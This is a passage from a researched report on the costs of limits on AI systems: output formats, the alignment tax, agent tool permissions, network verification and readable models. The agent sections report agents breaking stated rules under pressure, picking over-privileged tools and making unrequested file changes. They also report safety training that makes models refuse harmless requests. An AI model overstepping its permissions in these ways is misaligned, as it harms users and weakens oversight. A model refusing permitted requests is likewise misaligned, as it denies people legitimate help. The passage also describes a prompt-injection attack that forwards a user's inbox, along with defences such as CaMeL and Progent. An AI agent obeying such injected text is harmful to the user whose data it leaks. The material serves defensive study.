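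*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse pattern on three open-weight models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues had found small gains with the same Llama model, so the loss depends on the task, the prompt, the schema and the decoding program as well as the model.

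Very small models, which can run on a phone or laptop, may produce perfect forms with wrong contents. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 200 requests to schedule meetings. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, every answer fitted the schema and 91.5 percent were correct. With the schema enforced, every answer still fitted but only 48 percent were correct. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. Software that checks only the form would have accepted all of them. (Which tools a model may call at all is a separate limit, which the next section covers.)

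Sometimes a model appears to reason worse in a required format because it runs out of space. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve competition maths problems while filling in a long JSON form, but did not enforce the form. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, but about half its answers had hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit four times as high, it scored 84.0 percent. With a simple form that had a single reasoning field, it did as well as in free text.

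Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 percent with or without the long form, which Fan takes as evidence that stronger models have capacity to spare. But in two later repeats it scored only 60 and 63 percent with the form. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, but it still makes the first result less certain. On 133 harder problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent. This difference of seven problems could be chance, and it shrank to three when the model could think before answering.

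If a format reduces accuracy, the operator can let the model answer freely and then have it copy the answer into the format. For the open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them in two. The extra step roughly doubles the number of tokens.

### When a format saves time

Enforcing a format adds work for each token the model generates, but it can also reduce the number of tokens the model has to generate. For example, when a schema allows only one name for the next field, the Guidance library inserts that name directly instead of running the model for each token.

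Geng and colleagues timed several decoding programs with Llama 3.1 8B on the same hardware. From their median times for schemas that describe function calls, a 100-token answer would take about this long:

| Method | Wait for first token | Each later token | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.10 s | 15.4 ms | 1.6 s |
| Guidance | 0.24 s | 6.4 ms | 0.9 s |
| Llama.cpp | 0.20 s | 30.0 ms | 3.2 s |
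| Outlines | 3.65 s | 30.3 ms | 6.7 s |

The same limit can nearly halve the time or quadruple it, depending on the software. Outlines spends most of its initial wait translating the schema into its own rules. An operator who reuses one schema could save the result to avoid repeating this step.

A format can reduce token use much more by leaving out the reasoning. In the CRANE test, output under the answer-only grammar took about a sixth as many tokens as under CRANE, but fewer answers were correct. For a simple task, such as sorting messages into five categories, the reduction in tokens may justify some loss of accuracy.

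### The alignment tax

A schema can't keep a model from helping with a crime, because whether words are harmful depends on the answer they appear in. Developers therefore train models on examples of good and bad answers. This training is a soft limit, and it may affect abilities unrelated to safety.

The resulting loss is the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as

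tax = max(0, reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after).

If a model solves 80 percent of a set of problems before safety training and 74 percent afterwards, the tax is 6 points. If it solves 80 percent or more afterwards, the tax is zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) rules out a tax of zero by defining the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but researchers need to test whether the training causes a loss.

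According to the survey, Lin and colleagues did the first comprehensive study. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgements of its answers, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

*Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers often train such a model to reason, then train it to be safe. In the experiments, reasoning training improved the model's reasoning but made it less safe. Safety training then restored its safety but made it worse at reasoning. The researchers tried two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its abilities more.

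Two sets of examples can't show that every way of making a model safe has this effect. A before-and-after comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety, because any further training on material unlike the reasoning problems might weaken a model's reasoning. A fair test would give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on harmless material.

Later work suggests that the size of the loss depends on the method of safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax* describes a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and reasoning ability. It also describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.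 The 2025 survey concluded that the remedies available by then reduced the loss but still left a slight one.

Limits on output can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A chemistry student's question about a toxic gas can look much like a poisoner's. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that safety training raises the share of these that the model refuses from 50 to 95 percent. Suppose it also makes the model refuse 2 percent of the 990 harmless requests, all of which it used to answer. The training then prevents four or five more harmful answers per 1,000 requests, but the model also refuses about 20 harmless requests. Reasoning tests don't measure these refusals, so developers have to measure them separately, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

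## What do limited tools and permissions cost an AI agent?

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search an inbox, send a message or make a payment. The model reads the user's request and writes a tool call, for example a search for emails from Alice. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or declares the task finished. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop with a maximum number of steps, after which the task counts as a failure.

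The agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls. An operator can therefore check each call before the software carries it out.

### Told or enforced

An operator who doesn't want an email assistant to delete anything can leave out the delete tool, or write the rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2 percent when it appeared in an internal document. Those rates rose to 8.5 and 43.6 percent when the software pressed the models to finish. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), coding agents followed between 51.8 and 63.8 percent of the policies that applied to their work.

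A limit in a prompt can also reduce performance. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules and scored their work with hidden tests. Three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. It scored 100 percent with a neutral file of the same length, so the rules themselves caused the drop. One rule required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, which conflicted with another rule that required the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Codex CLI added the safeguard, and the hidden tests counted it as a mistake, though a different grader might have accepted it.

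Dhuri also put a software gate in front of a mock online service. It blocked all 11 forbidden requests that reached it, all from one agent. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that a gate like this doesn't change the model's preferences. An agent may therefore waste steps on calls that the software will refuse. Operators can reduce the waste by also telling the model about the limit. Shi and colleagues' software, for example, returns an error explaining each refusal, so that the model can try something else.

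### Five limits on an email assistant

Suppose an assistant can read and send a user's email, manage the calendar and pay for things. Its operator could enforce any of these limits:

| Limit | Example | What becomes impossible | What becomes slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool list | Email tools only | Moving a meeting in the calendar | Tasks the user must finish in another program |
| Read-only access | May read email and calendar | Sending a reply, deleting a message | Replies, which the user must copy and send |
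| Spending cap | $50 a day | Buying a $400 flight | Several small purchases, spread over days |
| Time and token caps | Ten minutes or 30 tool calls | Searching ten years of email in one go | Long tasks, which the user must restart |
| Approval | Ask before sending, paying or deleting | Replying while the user is asleep | Every task that includes such a step |

How much a limit hinders an agent depends on the request. If the user asks about the status of a project, the agent only has to read, so read-only access doesn't hinder it and may even prevent damage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that one coding agent, OpenHands, made unwanted changes to files in up to 30 percent of runs on one type of task. The paper attributes this to a file tool that kept write access even when the task only required reading.

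A list of allowed tools is a coarse limit, because an assistant that may send email may send anything to anyone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes finer limits on the recipient or amount in a call, the data a tool returns, and the authority one agent passes to another. Agents don't reliably limit themselves. In an experiment cited by *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of cases.

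Researchers have measured the effects of tool lists and approvals far more than those of caps on money, time or tokens, but some of their results suggest what a cap would do. In tests by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, the median run took 22 tool calls normally and 41 when the software pressed the agent to finish. A cap of 30 calls would have cut short more than half of the runs with that added pressure.

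Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes an agent that answers questions about company data. On its worst question, the agent used 100 steps and 145,463 tokens and still failed. A redesigned version answered the same question in 19 steps. A cap of 20 steps would have cut 80 steps from the failed run and still let the redesigned version finish, but a cap of 15 would have stopped the redesigned version four steps before it succeeded.

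### Planning before reading

An email assistant has to read text written by strangers. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. One item is to summarise the user's recent emails, and one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The model receives all of this as one stream of text and may obey the stranger. This attack is called prompt injection.

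*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that resist these attacks. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. In the action-selector design, the model translates the request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results of those actions. An assistant built this way could open a list of emails about a project but not summarise them.

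A less restrictive design has the model write a complete program before it reads any untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. If the user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to John, the program reads the calendar, has a second model, which has no tools, format the entries, and emails the result to John. Text hidden in a calendar entry could change what the email says but could not add a step to the program.

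This design works just as well for the request about John, but Alice's to-do list is a problem because the model would have to write the program before reading what the program should do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think planning first would not make an email assistant less useful for most purposes, since the choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text, but they didn't test this.

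*AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.97 percent of the tasks when there was no attack. The paper attributes this low score to overly rigid constraints. So small a model would probably fail some of the tasks without CaMeL too, so the constraints can't account for the full 70-point gap between this score and a perfect one.

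Researchers have also measured CaMeL's extra computing:

- On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).
- In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, *AttriGuard* (2026) found that it took between ten and a hundred times as long.
- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, input tokens rose by 64 percent and output tokens rose 35-fold. The added cost was $5.40, or about 32 cents a task, but the agent had five attempts at each task with the defence on, which may explain part of the increase.

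*AgentSys*, *Indirect Prompt Injections* and *AttriGuard* each propose a competing defence, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best results.

### Rules that change during the task

Progent, Shi and colleagues' own system, keeps a list of rules. Each rule permits calls to one tool with certain arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule permits. It doesn't need a complete plan at the start.

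In the example, the first rule lets the agent search only for Alice's email. The agent then learns from the to-do list that it also has to read recent emails and post a summary on Slack, a messaging service. A language model proposes rules for these tools, and a solver compares the new set of rules with the old one. The new set permits more, so the change needs approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model proposes allowing messages to that name only. This permits less than before, so Progent applies it automatically. Forwarding the inbox to a stranger would need a new rule for sending email, which the approver can refuse.

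On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) timed Progent on the benchmark's four groups of tasks. The average task took 4.0 to 11.7 seconds without a defence, depending on the group, and Progent added 0.2 to 1.7 seconds.

In the main experiments, which produced these results, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion of the rules automatically to imitate a careless user. When they fixed the rules at the start instead, the agent completed fewer tasks. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Reviewing takes that person's time, but only 6 percent of rule changes were expansions, so there would not be many to review.

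In tests, a simpler defence that removes every tool a task doesn't seem to need reduced task completion more than Progent did and let more attacks through. For example, if a task requires an email to Alice, the simpler defence has to allow emails to everyone or to no one, while Progent can allow emails only to Alice.

Newer models need less of this protection. Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4o, but with Claude Sonnet 4 only 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5 percent with Progent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test by an outside firm in which 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off. Those attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so new ones might succeed more often. But if a model already resists nearly all attacks, a restrictive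 design can prevent few more and may still make some tasks impossible.

### The cost of asking

An agent that needs approval to act can still finish its task as long as someone is there to answer. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the approvers were always away, so an agent that followed the rules had to leave its task unfinished.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured the burden on users who are present to supervise an agent. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those tasks. Some participants were asked to approve every action, some were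 asked to approve only those that a model had flagged, and some wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| | Approve everything | Model flags actions | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Having participants approve or refuse every action took about eight seconds per action. They refused about 6 percent of the actions that the tasks required, but allowed 40 percent of the actions nobody had asked for.

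Participants could have avoided most of the prompts by setting rules in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. No real money or email was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts.

Professionals don't seem to check permission prompts much more carefully. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97 percent of them. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automatic check stopped 89 percent of them. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Unnecessary prompts therefore seem to make people less likely to catch dangerous commands.

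Anthropic is describing its own product, and its testers weren't working on their own code. It also reports that teams using the automatic check complete about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), but those teams chose to use it and may already have been more productive. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the check blocks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists such false denials among the things that a test of any permission system should measure, along with delay and the burden on users.

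If an agent asks for permission too often, users may turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions had been approved automatically. Some users had turned off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often offer little between constant prompts and none except an automatic reviewer that the user can barely control.

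### When fewer tools help

Removing tools can also make an agent better at its work. The model has to process a description of every tool before it can choose one, and *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which the descriptions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens. Over 20 model calls, that adds up to about 1.1 million tokens. The model's provider can store the repeated descriptions, which makes them up to ten times cheaper, according to Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026).

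The best controlled evidence comes from GitHub's *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*. Engineers cut the coding assistant's standard tools from 40 to 13. Success on programming benchmarks rose by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and responses to real users arrived 400 milliseconds sooner on average. However, the assistant could still reach the other 27 tools by opening one of four groups, so the change reduced what the model had to read without removing any permissions.

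When an agent really can't use a tool, the effect depends on whether the task needs it. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) gave an agent 25 problems that mostly required reading system logs. The agent solved 8 with access to logs, team chat and project plans, and 9 with the logs alone, which is no real difference. It did noticeably worse when the logs were taken away too.

An operator can't always tell in advance which tools a task will need. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), a program ranked the tools for each request, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one from the top of the ranking. When the model was shown only the top tool, the right one was missing for 35 percent of requests. Showing it five tools raised overall accuracy from 65 to 73.3 percent, although longer lists made it more likely to pick the wrong tool from those shown.

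Stronger models work better with long lists of tools. In *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis with 100 tools, small models did better when they were given only the tools each question required, while large models did better with all 100.

In *Agents with Constraints* (2026), Development Seed, a company that builds software for environmental data, reports that its developers found agents with a few narrow tools were often more predictable and efficient. One of its demonstrations, an agent that reports on snow cover, fetches figures from reliable sources and puts them into a fixed template for a few cents per query. Development Seed recommends this approach when developers know in advance what users will ask, but does not compare it with a less limited agent.

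Vercel's result suggests that loosening restrictions can help an agent, even when it has fewer tools. Vercel's engineers replaced most of their agent's 17 tools with one that runs any command in an isolated copy of the company's data descriptions. On five test questions, the agent went from four correct answers to five, took 77 seconds instead of 275 on average, and used about 40 percent fewer tokens. Five questions are too few to establish the gain in accuracy. The old tools had restricted how the agent could search and reason, and the engineers concluded that those restrictions had been holding the model back.

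## Do limits make a learned system easier to predict and check?

When people say that limits make a learned system more predictable, they may mean that the limits cap how bad its output can get, let software prove things about the system, or let people foresee what it will do. A limit can do the first without doing either of the others.

The neural network in an earlier section has a formula that keeps the cooling plant's pump speed between 30 and 80 percent. The speed may still jump from 31 to 79 percent when the outdoor temperature rises by a tenth of a degree, so an engineer can't foresee the next setting. The limits also don't make it easier to prove that the speed never drops as the weather gets hotter, because the engineer still has to account for every temperature and every layer of the network.

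Being able to prove facts about a network doesn't mean people can predict its behaviour either, since software can now prove facts about networks that no person could follow by hand. In *Controllable AI and the power of local knowledge*, Scallan (2026) interviews the control theorist Carmen Amo Alonso, who studies how to build AI from components whose effects on behaviour are known in advance, as engineers know how an aluminium alloy will behave in a wing. This is a much more ambitious goal than setting a cap.

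### Checking a network with intervals

A program can't test every possible input to a network one at a time. It can, however, carry ranges through the network instead of single numbers, a method called interval bound propagation. Take a tiny network with inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, that computes

y = max(0, 2a − b) and z = y − 2a.

The term 2a lies between 0 and 2, so 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. Replacing negative values with zero puts y between 0 and 2. Subtracting 2a then puts z between 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2.

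The true range of z is only −1 to 0. If 2a is larger than b, then y = 2a − b and z = −b. Otherwise, y = 0 and z = −2a, which can't be below −1 because 2a is no larger than b. The interval calculation is loose because it treats y and 2a as independent. For z to reach 2, a would have to be 1 when computing y and 0 when computing 2a.

Apart from rounding errors, the calculated range always contains the true one, so the method never proves anything false. An operator who needs z to stay below 3 can get a proof with very little computation. The method can't prove that z stays at or below 0.5, even though it does.

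If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W, and those inputs lie within ε of a central point x₀, the outputs lie within |W|·ε of W·x₀, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Each layer starts from the previous layer's output range, so overestimates of the range build up in deep networks.

A checker can tighten the result by cutting the range of a into n equal pieces and treating each separately. The upper limit on z then falls to 2/n, so four pieces are enough to prove that z stays at or below 0.5. But cutting each of ten inputs into four pieces makes about a million combinations, and a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs.

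Checkers can instead split the max operations into cases. In the example, treating 2a > b and 2a ≤ b separately gives the exact range. But each max operation whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce a billion. Good checkers rarely need them all, because they drop a case as soon as they have proved it. Still, De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the exact problem is NP-complete. The time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

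### Training a network to be checkable

The formula z = max(−2a, −b) gives the same answers as the tiny network. Since −2a lies between −2 and 0 and −b lies between −1 and 0, a simple interval calculation gives z a range of −1 to 0, which is its exact range. How hard a function is to check therefore depends partly on how the network computes it, which training can influence.

Researchers mostly study this with image classifiers, requiring that no small change to the pixels change the network's answer. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change that does the most damage and trains the network on the altered picture. The search may miss the worst change, so it can underestimate the danger. Interval training overestimates the danger because it computes the loss from the worst output in the calculated range. To reduce that loss, the network has to give the right answer and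 keep its ranges narrow.

Recent methods of certified training, as this approach is called, combine the two. In its simplest form, the combination is

loss = (1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from intervals,

where a larger α makes the network easier to check and usually less accurate. Oddly, simple intervals work better in training than tighter bounds do. De Palma attributes this to their smoothness, which makes the loss easier to reduce step by step.

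### What the guarantee costs

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) measured the tradeoff by comparing networks of the same design. They trained a "teacher" network with adversarial training alone, then trained a "student" to imitate it while keeping the student's intervals narrow. The table gives percentages of test pictures. "Under attack" is the share that the network still classified correctly under a standard set of attacks. "Guaranteed" is the share for which a checker proved that no permitted change would make the network misclassify the picture.

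| Test (largest change per pixel) | Teacher, ordinary | Teacher, under attack | Student, ordinary | Student, under attack | Student, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (0.3) | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (2/255) | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object (1/255) | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

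A change of 2/255 is two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For each teacher, the checker tried ten pictures for up to 1,000 seconds each and proved none of them. De Palma tried 500 pictures with another set of teachers and, on CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, proved 1.2 percent of them for the teacher and 64.4 percent for the student. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 17.4 percent for the teacher and 32.6 percent for the student.

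On all the photographs, the student with certified training withstood fewer known attacks than its adversarially trained teacher. Certified training made the student's robustness provable, but lowered ordinary accuracy by between 7 and 20 points. The full loss is probably larger, because the teachers had already given up some accuracy in their own training. The CIFAR-10 teacher trained against larger changes scored 15 points lower on unaltered pictures than the other CIFAR-10 teacher.

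Better methods have reduced the loss of accuracy. With interval training alone, a CIFAR-10 network gets 67.5 percent ordinary and 56.0 percent guaranteed accuracy for the smaller change, both well below the student's figures. De Palma's method reaches 81.6 and 64.6 percent. For the larger change, the best guarantee in Melis and colleagues' comparison comes from SortNet, whose structure is limited so that its outputs can't change by more than its inputs. It reached 54.8 percent ordinary and 40.4 percent guaranteed accuracy, both higher than the student's.

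These are still weak classifiers. On ImageNet64, a downsized version of the ImageNet photograph collection, De Palma's networks averaged 28.6 percent ordinary accuracy and 14.1 percent guaranteed accuracy.

### How far the checkers have come

Researchers compare software that checks neural networks in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover thirteen tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

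One of the older tests uses 45 small networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked them, some of the proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. They proved the required property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

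Image networks remain much harder to check, even after certified training. For a new test, the organisers ran the competition's eventual winner, α,β-CROWN, on 60,000 questions about six such networks. It left 2,994 unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, or nearly 35 days of computing in total.

| CIFAR-10 network (change of 2/255) | Ordinary accuracy | Guaranteed accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
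| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network looks less robust than the narrower one but may be more so. If every unsettled picture turned out to be safe, its guaranteed accuracy would be 74.6 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the narrower network. An operator who needs the proof would still choose the narrower network, and might give up both accuracy and robustness to get it.

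A limit on a network's structure doesn't necessarily make it checkable. Another test uses traffic-sign classifiers in which nearly every parameter is +1 or −1, a restriction meant to save memory and energy. Only three tools settled any of the 45 questions about whether a change to the image could fool the network. The best tool settled 36, each time by finding such a change. Some of the tools may not support this kind of network.

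The checkers also make mistakes: eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times, and a new, unfinished tool 955 times. On one test of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the runner-up reported 123. The test's designers had removed most pictures with known counterexamples, and they warn that the test may not reveal false proofs.

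Many checkers use exact numbers in their proofs, but computers round numbers, and the rounding varies with the software and hardware. A property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof may therefore fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules to deal with this, but still describe them as a compromise.

### Models that people can read

To let people foresee what a model will do, some researchers restrict it to a form that people can read. One is the additive model:

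prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a curve for one input, so a user can work out any prediction by reading one value off each curve and adding the values. *DNAMite* (2024) calls a model a glass box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. A leading example is the explainable boosting machine from Microsoft Research, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as comparable in accuracy to well-known opaque models.

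Additive models are also easy to check, so limiting a system to this form helps with bounds, proof and foresight. Each input appears in only one term, so the mistake that loosened the range of z can't happen. If a power forecast adds a constant of 50 kilowatts, a weather curve that runs from 0 to 40 and a pump curve that runs from 10 to 60, its range is exactly 60 to 150 kilowatts, provided the two inputs can vary independently.

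The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that this must be so. When the data come in columns that mean something, such as age or number of arrests, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use to predict reoffending. A program called CORELS learned a model that predicts arrest within two years for three groups:

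- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three.

These rules and COMPAS had similar error rates on records from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that readable models match the best opaque models a machine could learn. Rudin supports that claim with other studies, which found little difference between standard and readable learning methods on this task.

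Rudin also argues that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses part of the benefit of being able to read them. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A fair test of how much a limit reduces performance normally holds the data fixed, so it would miss this gain.

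Readable models take more work. Somebody has to decide what "readable" means for the task, and finding the best short list of rules is a hard search problem, although CORELS solved the Broward County case in under a minute. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

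Readable models can take far less time to run than opaque ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models that screen people for heart disease from survey answers. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 0.8430, and the best opaque model, a large pretrained one named TabICL, scored 0.8440. To process 88,413 people, the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second and TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

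Readable models do not always match opaque ones in accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that Johansson and colleagues found opaque combinations of models more accurate on 16 drug-research tasks, though the loss from using a readable model was limited. It also describes a study of public-policy decisions that found no direct trade-off, but also no inherent advantage in explainability for readable models. The lack of an explainability advantage is a problem for Rudin, because the case for restricting a model's form depends on people understanding the result.

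Additive models lose accuracy when inputs matter mainly in combination. Suppose faster fans save the plant 10 kilowatts in dry air and waste 10 in humid air. An additive model has only one curve for fan speed, and if half the days are dry, the best curve is flat. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies missing such interactions as the drawback of additive models, and says that decision trees can't beat neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

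Images are an example, since the brightness of a single pixel means very little. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much better at computer vision, but argues that designers can build some readability into it without losing accuracy. That is a looser kind of readability than three rules on a page. For writing text, no set of rules or plots works nearly as well as a language model. The evidence that models can be readable with little loss of accuracy comes mostly from tables of data.

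### When the limit holds and the system still fails

All of this assumes that the limit applies to the quantity the operator cares about, and sometimes it doesn't. An answer can fit the required form and still be wrong, as in the meeting-scheduling test. A limit on average cost can be met even when some runs go far over it. An image network's guarantee against changes of two brightness levels doesn't cover fog or a tilted camera.

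A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If the hall's thermometer reads 2 degrees low, the software can hold the reading at 27 while the hall is at 29, and the logs will contain no violations. Typing errors also produce bad inputs, and Rudin reports that errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. If people mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries. A limit on the score would not catch these errors, because a wrong score can still fall within the limit. Using fewer inputs would prevent most of them.

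Conditions may also differ from those in the training data. The traffic-sign network that did best on German signs was 96.5 percent accurate on them, but only 88.2 percent accurate on Belgian signs and 81.5 percent on Chinese ones, even though its parameters were restricted. Rudin describes a medical network, studied by Zech and colleagues, that relied on the word "portable" printed on x-ray pictures. The word identified the type of x-ray machine, so the network's accuracy could drop at a hospital with different equipment, even though each answer would still be one of the permitted diagnoses. During California's 2018 wildfires, a proprietary model that Google used rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while other models showed it to be dangerous. "Ideal" was also a permitted answer, and nobody outside the company could find out what had gone wrong.

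Statistical guarantees fail in this way when the population changes, as an earlier section described. A hard cap on an output still holds when conditions change, but it can then be too low. For example, capping pump speed at 80 percent may allow enough cooling for a computer hall on any day up to 38 degrees, but in a heatwave of 43 degrees the hall may need 95 percent. The software will then keep the pumps at 80 percent, and the computers will overheat.

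Optimisation makes each of these errors more likely to matter, because software that gains by approaching a limit will usually end up at it. The chiller AI, for example, brought its water to exactly the 45-degree maximum, and the simulated runner used up its speeding allowance.

Suppose the hall's limit is 27 degrees, and its temperature differs from the software's target by a random error with a standard deviation of half a degree. The hall will be too warm half the time if the software aims for 27, and about 2 percent of the time if it aims for 26. With an old controller that kept the hall at 24, the operator would never have found out whether 27 was the right limit or whether the thermometer was accurate, so operators should recheck their limits before giving them to an optimiser.

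The operator can also add a safety margin, but aiming for 8.5 degrees instead of the 9-degree cap on chilled water raises the plant's power draw from 118 to 124.5 kilowatts.

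## Could a bounded general AI compete with an unbounded one?

The limits described so far apply to systems with a known job, such as cooling a hall or managing email. Some researchers also want to limit artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence, which would do it better. They fear that such an agent might pursue goals its operator never intended, and that nobody could stop it. They propose limits meant to keep most of the benefits of such AI while removing what makes it dangerous. The main objection is that anyone who accepts the limits will lose out to someone who doesn't.

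### What each proposal limits

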